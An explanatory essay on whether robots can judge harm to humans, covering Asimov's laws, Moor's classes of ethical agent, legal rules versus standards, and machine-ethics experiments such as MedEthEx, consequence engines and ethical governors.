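# Whether robots can judge harm to humans, and what the law must specify if they cannot

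## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical principles or reasoning into machines, and harm to people is one of its oldest subjects. Lawmakers have long forbidden people to harm one another and could assume that people know roughly what harm is, but they cannot assume that robots do. Harm is a setback to a person's wellbeing or interests, though philosophers dispute what the setback should be measured against.

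Suppose a frail woman in her eighties has a care robot at home, and a law requires the robot not to let her come to harm. One morning she sets off up a steep path. Nobody attacks her, and the robot works as designed. The philosopher Tom Sorell used a similar case in *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* (The Conversation, 2017).

The robot would need to detect that she is leaving for the hill and not the letterbox. It would also need to estimate how steep and wet the path is, how steady she is on her feet today, how likely she is to fall, and how badly a fall would hurt her given the condition of her bones. All of this is hard, but better sensors and medical data can make it easier.

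The robot also has several decisions to make. Every walk carries some risk, so it needs a threshold for how likely a broken hip must be before allowing the walk counts as letting her come to harm, whether that is one in a thousand or one in ten. It needs a baseline, which is the situation it compares an outcome with to decide whether someone was harmed. If the robot locks the door, she does not fall, but she loses the exercise, the view and the say over her own morning. Compared with the walk she would have had, the locked door may be the harm. The robot must also decide whether the risk is hers to take, as Sorell thinks it often is. Finally, it must choose what to do. It could warn her, go with her, telephone her daughter or stand in the doorway, though standing in the doorway could knock her over.

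The robot in this case is hypothetical, but people already use simpler care robots at home. ElliQ, for instance, offers older adults reminders and conversation. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* (2025) announced a report that recommends the UK government introduce rules specifically for such robots.

### Asimov's First Law

The best-known law of this kind is fictional. Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

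Asimov wrote the laws partly to show how they go wrong. In "Runaround" two men on Mercury send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium, and a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy it. Speedy retreats when the danger grows and advances again to follow the order when the danger fades, so it keeps circling the selenium. The men break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger and telling Speedy that they will die without the selenium. Because the First Law outranks the other two, Speedy then fetches the selenium.

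The First Law gives a robot two very different duties, which the robot philosopher Sean Welsh illustrated in *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast episode (Bartneck, 2021). The duty not to injure means that a robot that meets a child on a bridge must not push the child into the river. The duty to prevent harm means that a robot on its way to buy milk must not carry on to the shop if it passes a child drowning in a pond.

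A robot can avoid many injuries to people by keeping still. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* contrasts factory robots, which shut down when a person comes near, with a care robot, which might need to catch an old person who falls and would fail by shutting down. The duty to prevent harm also has no obvious limit. The philosopher James Moor noted in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that a robot that took this duty seriously might have to roam the world looking for people to protect, or interfere with its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk. The duty also covers the woman on the hill path. Nobody proposes that the robot should push her, but as Sorell observed, it would break the First Law if it respected her choice and stood back.

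Sometimes a robot cannot satisfy both duties at once. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) describes a robot that meets a person walking towards a hole. The robot scores how dangerous each of its possible actions would be for the person, from 0 for completely safe to 10 for very dangerous. Standing still scores 10, because the person falls in. Steering into the person's path scores 4, because the two collide at low speed. The collision is the better outcome, but if it would injure the person, the First Law, read strictly, forbids both the collision and standing still.

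Ignorance is another gap, because a robot can obey a law against harm only as far as it can tell that harm is coming. Asimov saw this gap too. In his novel *The Naked Sun*, which Bartneck cites, one robot poisons an arrow and another hands it to a boy, and neither knows about the poison.

### Four kinds of ethical agent and three questions

In 2006 Moor published a scheme that sorts machines by the part ethics plays in how they work. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. His examples include the robot jockeys that ride camels in Qatar, which reduce the need for child jockeys although nothing inside the robots concerns children's welfare.

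An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations in its design, usually as safety features. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), gave the example of a robot that stops when it detects a person walking in front of it. The robot needs only a sensor and an automatic response because its engineers have already thought about harm.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. Under Moor's definition, the machine must also cope with a variety of situations and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Winfield puts his own robot, the one that scores the hole and the collision, in this class because it models the consequences of its actions and uses ethical rules to choose between them. He acknowledges that its rules are hard-coded and that it cannot justify its choices afterwards. The classification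 seems generous by Moor's definition, since a single scale of danger leaves little room for principles to conflict. But Moor (2007) allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only by degree.

A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity for thoughts that are about something. Moor's example is a normal adult human. A care robot of this kind would understand why the walk matters to the woman, and might deserve blame for letting her go. No such robot exists. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full ones were too ambitious a goal and implicit ones too modest. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) applies the scheme to European AI law and places most current systems, including self-driving cars, among the implicit agents. It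 also reviews the objection that the scheme considers only the machine's internal workings, when designers, users and institutions share responsibility for what the machine does.

The scheme is still useful for separating three questions that the phrase "judging harm" combines: whether a robot can avoid harm, whether it can recognise harm, and whether it can judge when harm is justified.

A robot can avoid harming people without having a concept of harm. The robot that stops for pedestrians does this in the one situation its designers foresaw, but its stopping is not evidence that it could tell whether a walk would be bad for someone.

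Recognising harm means identifying harmful outcomes in situations that nobody listed beforehand, such as telling whether someone lying on the grass has fallen or is resting, or predicting the effects of a habit over many years. Welsh's example is a greasy burger, which does little damage once but may cause a heart condition in someone who eats one every night for a decade or two. A robot could recognise harm without weighing anything. It might just raise an alarm and leave the response to a nurse, which would put it somewhere between Moor's implicit and explicit agents.

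Judging when harm is justified takes ethical judgement, which means deciding what ought to be done by weighing moral considerations rather than obeying a limit someone else has set. A nurse who gives an injection, for example, hurts the patient for the patient's good. The robot beside the hole faces a small version of that choice, and the robot on the hill path faces a much harder one. Such choices require an explicit agent, but people might not want even a competent one to make them. Moor remarked that a robot could be perfectly able to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, and she would probably still prefer to decide for herself.

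### Rules, standards and technical standards

Whether a robot needs all three abilities to obey a law depends largely on how legislators write it. A *legal rule*, such as a speed limit, has content that legislators fix in advance. A *legal standard*, such as a duty to drive with due care, leaves its content for someone to judge case by case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by whether the content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard.

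Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by who makes the value judgements. With a rule, the legislature has made all the relevant value judgements by the time the law comes into force, whereas a standard leaves some of them to the people who apply the law, on the street or in the courtroom. The US Constitution contains both. The requirement that a president be at least thirty-five is a rule, which anyone can check against a birth certificate. The bans on "excessive" bail and "cruel" punishments are standards, because someone applying them must judge what is excessive or cruel.

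Making a rule precise also makes it somewhat arbitrary. People do not change in any morally important way on turning thirty-five. A rule that forbade care robots to let anyone over eighty onto a slope steeper than one in ten would keep a fit woman of eighty-one off a hill that a dizzy woman of seventy-nine could climb. A standard can fit the person better, but its application is harder to predict because people disagree about what is cruel or excessive, and they would surely disagree about what is harmful.

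The two forms often work together. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) describes how Dutch law supplements its detailed traffic rules with a general ban on causing danger on the road. The ban covers dangerous driving that no specific rule forbids, and it overrides a specific rule where following that rule would cause danger. Prakken also recounts how Californian police stopped a self-driving Google car doing 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone. The police held that the car, though within the speed limit, had broken a provision against driving so slowly as to impede the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic".

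Engineers use "standard" to mean a *technical standard*, a document from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that sets engineering requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines it as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Unlike a legal standard, which is binding but open, a technical standard is usually detailed but voluntary. Manufacturers still follow technical standards, often because doing so helps them show that they have met a law. Under the European Union's formal process for this, the Commission asks a European standards body to write a "harmonised standard" in support of a particular piece of legislation, and publishes a reference to the standard once it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover.

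At the start of 2026, the standard in force for care robots was ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014), which sets safety requirements for mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. Its intended replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 and also covers service robots in commercial use. A standard of this type could specify how hard a robot may hold the woman's arm, but an engineering requirement is less likely to settle whether the robot should take her arm at all.

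A law can be categorical and still be a standard rather than a rule. Waldron takes an example from the legal scholars William Twining and David Miers, who point to the European Convention on Human Rights. It bans torture and inhuman and degrading treatment outright, in words that are general and evaluative. "Do not let her come to harm" looks like a rule because it is short and has no exceptions, but "harm" is a similarly general and evaluative word. The woman's broken hip is a fact, but judging it worse for her than a year spent indoors is an evaluation, and the law as worded leaves someone else to make it.

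A legal standard seems to demand judgement from whoever must follow it, and a human being can supply that judgement. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, considered a "reasonable speed" statute that came before an Ohio court in 1917. He argued that such a law guides drivers, despite the complaint that it is too vague to do so, because it calls on them to use their own practical reasoning to work out what speed suits the circumstances. If the driver is a robot, the legislature has left part of the law's content to a machine that may be incapable of practical reasoning.

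A court cannot supply the missing judgement in time, because courts usually deal with past conduct. Prakken pointed out that an autonomous system has to determine whether its next action is lawful while it is running, often with no human able to check or override it. He includes care robots among such systems and gives the example of one that fails to administer medication on time. The difficulty remains if the law holds a person responsible instead of the machine. That person then has to ensure that the machine behaves lawfully, and someone still has to decide what lawful behaviour on the hill path would be.

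Someone could do the judging for the robot before it leaves the factory, by turning the standard into limits that a machine can follow without understanding them. Something would probably be lost, as it is when a judge turns an open standard into a rule.

### Four positions

Researchers, lawyers and legislators have answered the problem in four main ways, and it is possible to hold more than one of them.

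- Engineers can build robots that predict and weigh harm well enough to make the judgement themselves.
- The duty not to harm belongs to the people who design, sell and use robots, which is how the European Parliament read Asimov's laws in 2017.
- Legislators and standards bodies can do the judging beforehand and give the robot limits, such as a maximum force, that it only has to obey.
- Robots can learn what counts as harm from human examples and human language, without anyone having to define it for them first.

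## The case that robots can be built to judge harm

The case for building judgement into robots starts from the fact that designers cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet. A factory arm repeats movements that an engineer has checked, but a robot working unsupervised in a home will face situations it was never tested in. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that people could trust such a machine only if its behaviour met appropriate norms beyond ordinary product safety. To minimise harm, the machine would have to be "cognisant" of the harm its actions might do and choose between them accordingly, even if such words apply to machines only as metaphors. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) opens with that passage, then describes a robot intended to choose its actions in this way.

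In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson similarly proposed giving robots ethical principles that they could apply to situations nobody had anticipated, and could cite if asked to justify themselves. The Andersons thought programming the right response to every situation would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Engineers could instead bar a robot from any action that raises an ethical concern, but then it could not do much of the work that would help people. For example, a care robot that must never bother a patient could not remind her to take her pills.

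Critics said that machines lack emotions and so cannot appreciate how their actions affect people's feelings. The Andersons replied that a machine might learn to perceive emotions and take them into account without having any, and that emotion and favouritism often make people behave worse. Critics also asked whose ethics a robot should follow. The Andersons answered that robots work in narrow settings, where most ethicists agree about most cases, and that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) saw a problem with such restrictions, because a decision not to act also has moral implications.

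None of this shows that a robot can have the judgement it needs. From the mid-2000s, researchers tried to show that it can by having programs learn from ethicists' verdicts, having robots simulate the consequences of their actions, and expressing ethics in formal logic.

### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen began with a program called Jeremy, which followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism (*An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). For each person an action would affect, a user entered how pleasant the effect would be, from 2 down to −2, and how likely it was, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two numbers, added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total. A very unpleasant but unlikely effect counted for −0.4. A machine can do this arithmetic at least as well as a person, but the team gave up the theory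 because utilitarianism could approve of killing one person to save five.

They turned to W. D. Ross, a philosopher who held that people have several duties at once, such as avoiding harm, doing good and keeping promises. Each duty is *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, and the team objected that people could use intuition to excuse almost anything. With their next program, MedEthEx, they tried to learn a method for making that decision from cases on which ethicists agreed.

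MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. A person scored both actions on three duties:

- *Avoid harm* runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe harm that was preventable, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
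- *Do good* runs from −2, if the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly, to +2, if this one will.
- *Respect autonomy* is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker believes is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free from outside pressure and from influences such as pain or irrational fear.

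In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die of his infection without it. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. Trying again therefore has the higher total, 3 against −2. The ethicists still judged that the worker must accept the refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body.

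MedEthEx worked with the differences between the two actions, subtracting the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. It learned from four cases:

| The patient refuses | Right action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| a drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour that it is unsafe | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
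| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Anderson and colleagues said that fixed weights for the duties could not reproduce these verdicts, and the table confirms this. The antibiotic verdict requires autonomy to weigh more than four-thirds as much as the other two duties combined, while the chemotherapy verdict requires it to weigh less than those two combined.

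The team therefore used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for conditions that are true of every correct verdict and of none of the same verdicts reversed. It produced four conditions, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable:

- The action is at least 3 ahead on autonomy, whatever the other scores.
- It is at most 1 behind on avoiding harm, 3 behind on doing good and 1 behind on autonomy.
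- It is at least 1 ahead on avoiding harm and at most 2 behind on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 ahead on doing good and at most 2 behind on autonomy.

In ordinary language, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Nobody had entered this principle by hand. It gives harm more weight than lost benefit, as Ross did.

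The scoring allows 18 cases, and the principle covered the 14 that the program had not seen. This is modest generalisation, since those 14 are other combinations of the same scores for the same dilemma. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, claimed success only "in a limited domain".

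A one-point change in a score can reverse the advice. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes MedEthEx as advising the worker to try again when a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic, because he may not foresee the consequences and so is not fully autonomous. The program can produce both this advice and the opposite verdict on the religious patient. If accepting the refusal scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2, trying again is 4 ahead on avoiding harm, 4 ahead on doing good and only 2 behind on autonomy, which meets the third condition. The person entering the scores therefore has to make the difficult judgement of whether the patient's refusal is really his own.

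The Andersons next put the principle into a NAO, a small humanoid robot, which could find a patient, bring her medicine, talk to her and email an overseer. The overseer, typically a physician, entered when each dose was due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also entered the same details for the benefit the patient would lose. The robot updated its scores as the hours passed. It reminded the patient once a reminder was the better action under the principle, and contacted the overseer only when she stood to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons believed this was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle, though it could choose among only a few actions. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later applied the approach to a wider eldercare role, in simulation and on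 a real robot.

The principle gives a sensible answer for the woman on the hill path, if someone can supply the scores. If she knows the path is icy and wants to go anyway, the robot should let her go. If she wrongly thinks the ice has melted, the robot should tell her.

Jerry Kaplan, who taught AI and ethics at Stanford, worried that nobody could know why a learning program had arrived at a particular rule (Deng, 2015, *The Robot's Dilemma*, a feature in *Nature*). This objection is stronger against neural networks than against MedEthEx, whose whole principle fits into four lines that an ethicist can read and dispute.

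### Simulating the consequences

Winfield and colleagues gave their robot no past verdicts to learn from. It relied on a *consequence engine*, a simulator inside a robot that predicts what each possible action would do to the robot and to people nearby. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats four steps:

1. A tracker reports where the robot, the people and the hazards are.
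2. The engine takes one possible action and simulates the robot carrying it out while everyone else continues as they are.
3. An evaluator scores the predicted outcome on the 0-to-10 danger scale, for the robot as well as for each person.
4. Once the engine has tried every action, a layer of "safety/ethical logic" compares the scores and tells the controller which actions to prefer.

With the robot's own danger and its other two moves added, the scores for the person walking towards a hole might be:

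| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

Under the decision rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead and to the right. The rule is crude because any difference in the person's score outweighs any harm to the robot, so the robot would drop into the hole to spare someone a slight bump.

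To test the idea, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. A's engine ran every half second. The simulator worked about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each half second, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about 30 possible moves.

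Because there were so many moves to score, the team replaced the table with a formula that drew A towards its goal and, when H was in danger, more strongly towards H. The formula included no extra penalty for getting close to H, since the robots' ordinary sensors already prevented collisions. The trials therefore tested whether A could predict and prevent a fall, but not whether it could weigh a collision against a fall, the part of the example that looks most like ethical judgement.

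On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and cut across H's path, triggering H's collision avoidance, which turned H away. This saved H in every run, and A then carried on to its goal.

The team then added a second proxy human, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole, pointing towards it. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one in 19 (about 58%) and both in 3 (9%). In the other 14, it tried to reach both at once and reached neither, which Deng called a "helpless dither".

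The successes were due to noise. Nothing in the engine favoured H over H2, so a symmetrical start would leave A stuck between them. But the robots never started in exactly the same positions or at the same moment, and the engine checked for danger only twice a second. Sometimes a check caught one robot in danger slightly before the other, and A went to that one. After the first rescue, A faced the simpler problem of saving one robot, which it could always solve, and it saved the other robot too if time remained. The 58% therefore measures how often small differences in position or timing broke the tie. Exact ties would be rarer outside a laboratory, so a robot like A might dither less there, but chance differences in timing would still determine whom it saved.

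A single line of code could have broken the tie, for example by always choosing H. The team deliberately left it out because they believed such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. Deng asked what the rule should be if one of the two were a child and the other an adult, and noted that people do not agree on that either.

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the method to two NAO robots and tested all three of Asimov's laws. A blue robot had the ethical layer, and a slower red one played the human. The experimenters designated one of the two tables in the arena as dangerous. The blue robot used the direction of the red robot's gaze to guess which table the red robot was heading for. It then simulated where both robots would end up for each of up to five destinations it could choose: the two tables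 and three points along the red robot's predicted path.

The blue robot calculated the red robot's safety from its final distance *d* to the dangerous table, in metres, as 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))). This score is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the score was above 0.75, the blue robot ranked its options by its own safety and by whether it was obeying orders. Otherwise, it ranked them only by the red robot's safety. The score reaches 0.75 at about 36 centimetres, so for this robot harm to a human meant ending up within that distance of a particular table. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers in the formula arbitrarily and reported that other values gave similar behaviour.

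The four experiments went as Asimov's ranking requires:

- When it had no orders and nobody was in danger, the blue robot avoided the dangerous table.
- Ordered to go to the dangerous table, it went.
- When the red robot headed for danger, it moved in to block the way, although this brought it closer to the danger itself.
- Ordered to go to the safe table while the red robot headed for the dangerous one, it first stopped the red robot and then carried out the order.

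A consequence engine depends on its model of the human being, which Vanderelst and Winfield expected to be the hardest component to build. Their model assumed that the human walks in a straight line, stops for obstacles, is less safe nearer the danger and likes the robot to obey. They argued that a model need only be as detailed as the robot's job requires. One of their examples was RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the body to estimate a patient's comfort as it lifts her from bed. That approach is plausible for a robot with one physical task, but a home care robot would need to model much more of a person's life.

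Nallur raised a different concern, that the ethics of such a robot are extremely fragile. A typing error in the code that scores outcomes could reverse the robot's priorities. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves later showed how easily someone could make an ethical robot aggressive.

### Vetoes, double effect and proof

Other researchers preferred explicit logic, partly because it makes a robot's behavior predictable. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Deng that an army would not want a robot working out its ethical rules in the middle of a mission. His *ethical governor* is a program that checks a military robot's proposed actions, such as firing a missile, against constraints drawn from the law of war and allows only those that are permissible under them. Arkin argued that robots with such a check could sometimes behave better than soldiers, who may break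 the rules of combat.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. An unmanned vehicle was assigned to strike enemy targets, but not when civilians were nearby. The team varied the vehicle's position relative to the attack zone and to buildings such as hospitals and homes, and the governor calculated when a strike was permissible.

Nallur noted that a veto of this kind can guarantee that a robot never enters a forbidden state, and that the robot can report which constraint stopped it. But he found no experiments on how well such robots chose between several actions in difficult situations. He also wrote that no known governor could infer whether an attack was proportionate, meaning whether the harm was acceptable in relation to the military objective. A computer can measure the distance to a hospital, but judging proportionality requires the weighing that Wallach and Allen had in mind.

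Arkin and a colleague, Shim, later developed another governor, which monitored people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Its rules came from medical guidelines and expert reviews, and it intervened when, for instance, the patient began to yell.

Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist in Lisbon, and Ari Saptawijaya wrote a logic program that judges when harm is justified by applying the *doctrine of double effect*. The doctrine holds that deliberately inflicting harm is wrong even for a good end, but harm that is only a side effect of doing good may be acceptable. The standard illustration is a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Many people would pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one bystander, but would refuse to push a bystander in front of it to stop it.

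The numbers are the same in both versions, so a program that only counts deaths cannot tell them apart. To do so, a program has to reason about what would have happened without the bystander. Pulling the lever would still have saved the five if the side track had been empty, so the bystander's death does nothing to save them. In the pushing version, nothing else would have stopped the trolley, so the plan works only by using him. Deng reports that the program could decide such cases. It could also apply the subtler *doctrine of triple effect*, which separates harm that someone intends from harm that is merely necessary to the result.

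This comes closer to ethical judgement than anything the e-pucks did, but the program had to determine much less, because the description of a trolley problem already includes who will die under each option. Tolmeijer and colleagues list an earlier program by Pereira and others among the systems that take a case written in logic as input, and whose only evaluation was that the results looked reasonable.

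Logic also offers a way to check an ethical robot more thoroughly than trials can. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine for *model checking*, in which software examines every possible run of a program. They placed a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

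They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human. In a further calculation, the first human never fell in and the second fell in 71.8% of the time. The results differed because the robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until the humans had moved, and its first move was always to the far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human.

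The team also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each one lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, a robot in the hole, a human in a collision and a robot in a collision. The model checker covered all 65,536 possibilities. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same result for every other action.

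The theorem guarantees that the engine follows its priorities, given its predictions. It cannot guarantee that the predictions are accurate, because it concerns what the robot believes. It also cannot establish whether the priorities are right. Dennis and colleagues wrote that someone has to decide that externally. They noted that the engine looks only one action ahead, so it could choose an action that leaves it with only harmful options. The engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which they thought too simple for home robots that must balance a person's privacy against the need to report a problem.

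Proof can also be slow. Nallur cites a related project on an unmanned aircraft in which verifying four properties took four days, and he concludes that model checkers cannot keep up with circumstances that change during operation.

### What people supplied

The robots in these experiments sensed very little on their own. In the 2014 trials, an external motion-tracking system supplied robot A with H's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop. The team had programmed the arena into the simulator beforehand, so A's model could not have accounted for a new obstacle. In 2017, four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets. MedEthEx relied on a person to judge how autonomous a refusal was, and the medication robot relied on a physician to specify how harmful a missed dose would be.

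People also fixed the options. The health worker could accept or try again, robot A could move to one of about 30 points, and the governor could permit a strike or forbid it. No robot could choose to call for help or shout a warning unless someone had listed that option. The designers also set the scores, and they or the ethicists they consulted decided whose safety came first.

The experiments support part of the argument from foresight. Nobody programmed robot A with the place where it would meet H, and nobody gave MedEthEx the answers to its 14 remaining cases. Both worked out results that their designers had not specified, but only for kinds of harm that their designers had listed. If its designers had listed falls as harmful, an engine of this type might predict that the woman will fall on the hill path, but it could not discover that a year indoors might be worse for her.

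Few of these systems were used on robots. Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two earlier projects that had put ethical behaviour on physical robots, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. When Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, they found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and only about a quarter used a robot, real or simulated. About three in four needed a person to prepare the input by hand, though large AI models have since reduced this work for the robots they run. More than half of the papers reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios.

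The field also had no agreed way to tell whether an ethical machine worked. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks and no consensus on the correct outputs, and they recommended that experts in each domain collect typical cases and agree on the answers. According to Nallur, the most popular test was a simulated dilemma, especially the trolley problem. A care robot is unlikely ever to face that dilemma in its daily work, which will include dealing with patients who refuse their pills.

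## The case that the duty not to harm belongs to people

In the experiments on ethical robots, people chose the scores, the options and whose safety came first. Some researchers and lawmakers think the law should bind only those people. They see a robot as a product, so the duty not to harm anyone falls on those who design, sell or use it, as it does with a car or a lawnmower.

### The Principles of Robotics

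In September 2010 two UK research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics, where fourteen delegates from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drew up a set of rules. The delegates included Tom Sorell and Alan Winfield, who later built the robots with consequence engines. The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) reprinted them in a journal as *Principles of robotics*.

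The delegates thought Asimov's laws would not work in practice, because a robot could hardly know "all the possible ways a human might come to harm" or understand every order. They gave more weight to the objection that the laws address robots as if they were people, whereas the humans who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law".

Progress in robotics could weaken the objection about knowledge, since robots might come to recognise more kinds of harm, but it would not affect the objection about whom the law binds. The delegates regarded robots as tools, and a robot would remain a tool even if it judged harm perfectly.

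In outline, their rules are:

1. Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
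4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Makers should not use deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in the group, explained in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) that the first three rules were meant to correct Asimov's three laws. She also recalled that the academics worried most about how readily people identify with robots and become confused about what they are, because this would let companies and governments set up a robot as the responsible party.

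The corrected version leaves out the half of the First Law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. None of the five rules requires anyone to build a robot that prevents harm. The original web page, EPSRC's *Principles of robotics*, summarised the First Law as a ban on doing anything that would harm a human and did not mention inaction. The 2017 reprint quotes the law in full but adds no rule about inaction. A care robot that watched the woman set off up an icy hill and did nothing would comply with all five rules, unless an existing law required its maker or owner to protect her.

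The delegates recognised that someone would have to weigh harm against other things. Their commentary describes a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. Designers must balance the medical benefit against that person's privacy and right to control their own life, for example by refusing treatment. The designer therefore makes the judgement instead of the robot. Unlike the robot, the designer can think about autonomy, but has never met the patient and does not know what the weather will be on the morning she goes for a walk.

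### The European Parliament on Asimov

The European Parliament took a similar view of Asimov's laws and made it firmer between the draft and final text. Its legal affairs committee produced the *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) in May 2016. The full Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the following February. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in its *Civil law rules on robotics* procedure file. The resolution made recommendations to the European Commission and did not itself create law.

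The draft and the resolution both contain a recital, a clause that gives reasons, which states that Asimov's laws are rules for the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". The draft limited this to the period "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". The resolution dropped the limit and added that the robots include those with "built-in autonomy and self-learning".

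The draft left open the possibility that a self-aware robot might one day take over the duty. Under the resolution, the duty stays with people, however capable the robot becomes. The change also removed a confusion, since a robot's self-awareness has no obvious bearing on whether programmers can turn Asimov's laws into code.

A recital on liability changed in the same way. In the draft, the committee said that autonomous robots are less like simple tools, and called for rules on how a machine could be held "partly or entirely" responsible. The Parliament kept the remark about tools but asked only whether the law needed new rules on the liability of "various actors". The Parliament therefore disagreed with the British group about what robots are, but agreed that Asimov's laws bind people.

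Most press coverage of the draft focused on its idea of legal personhood for robots. Robohub's opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called this a shame and argued that the most important recommendation was a code of ethical conduct for roboticists.

### What "cannot be converted into machine code" means

The Parliament's claim about machine code is too strong if taken literally. In 2017 experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield ran a version of all three laws on a NAO robot by defining harm as ending up close to a particular table. The Parliament presumably meant that nobody can write code for "harm" as Asimov used the word, to cover anything bad that might happen to a person.

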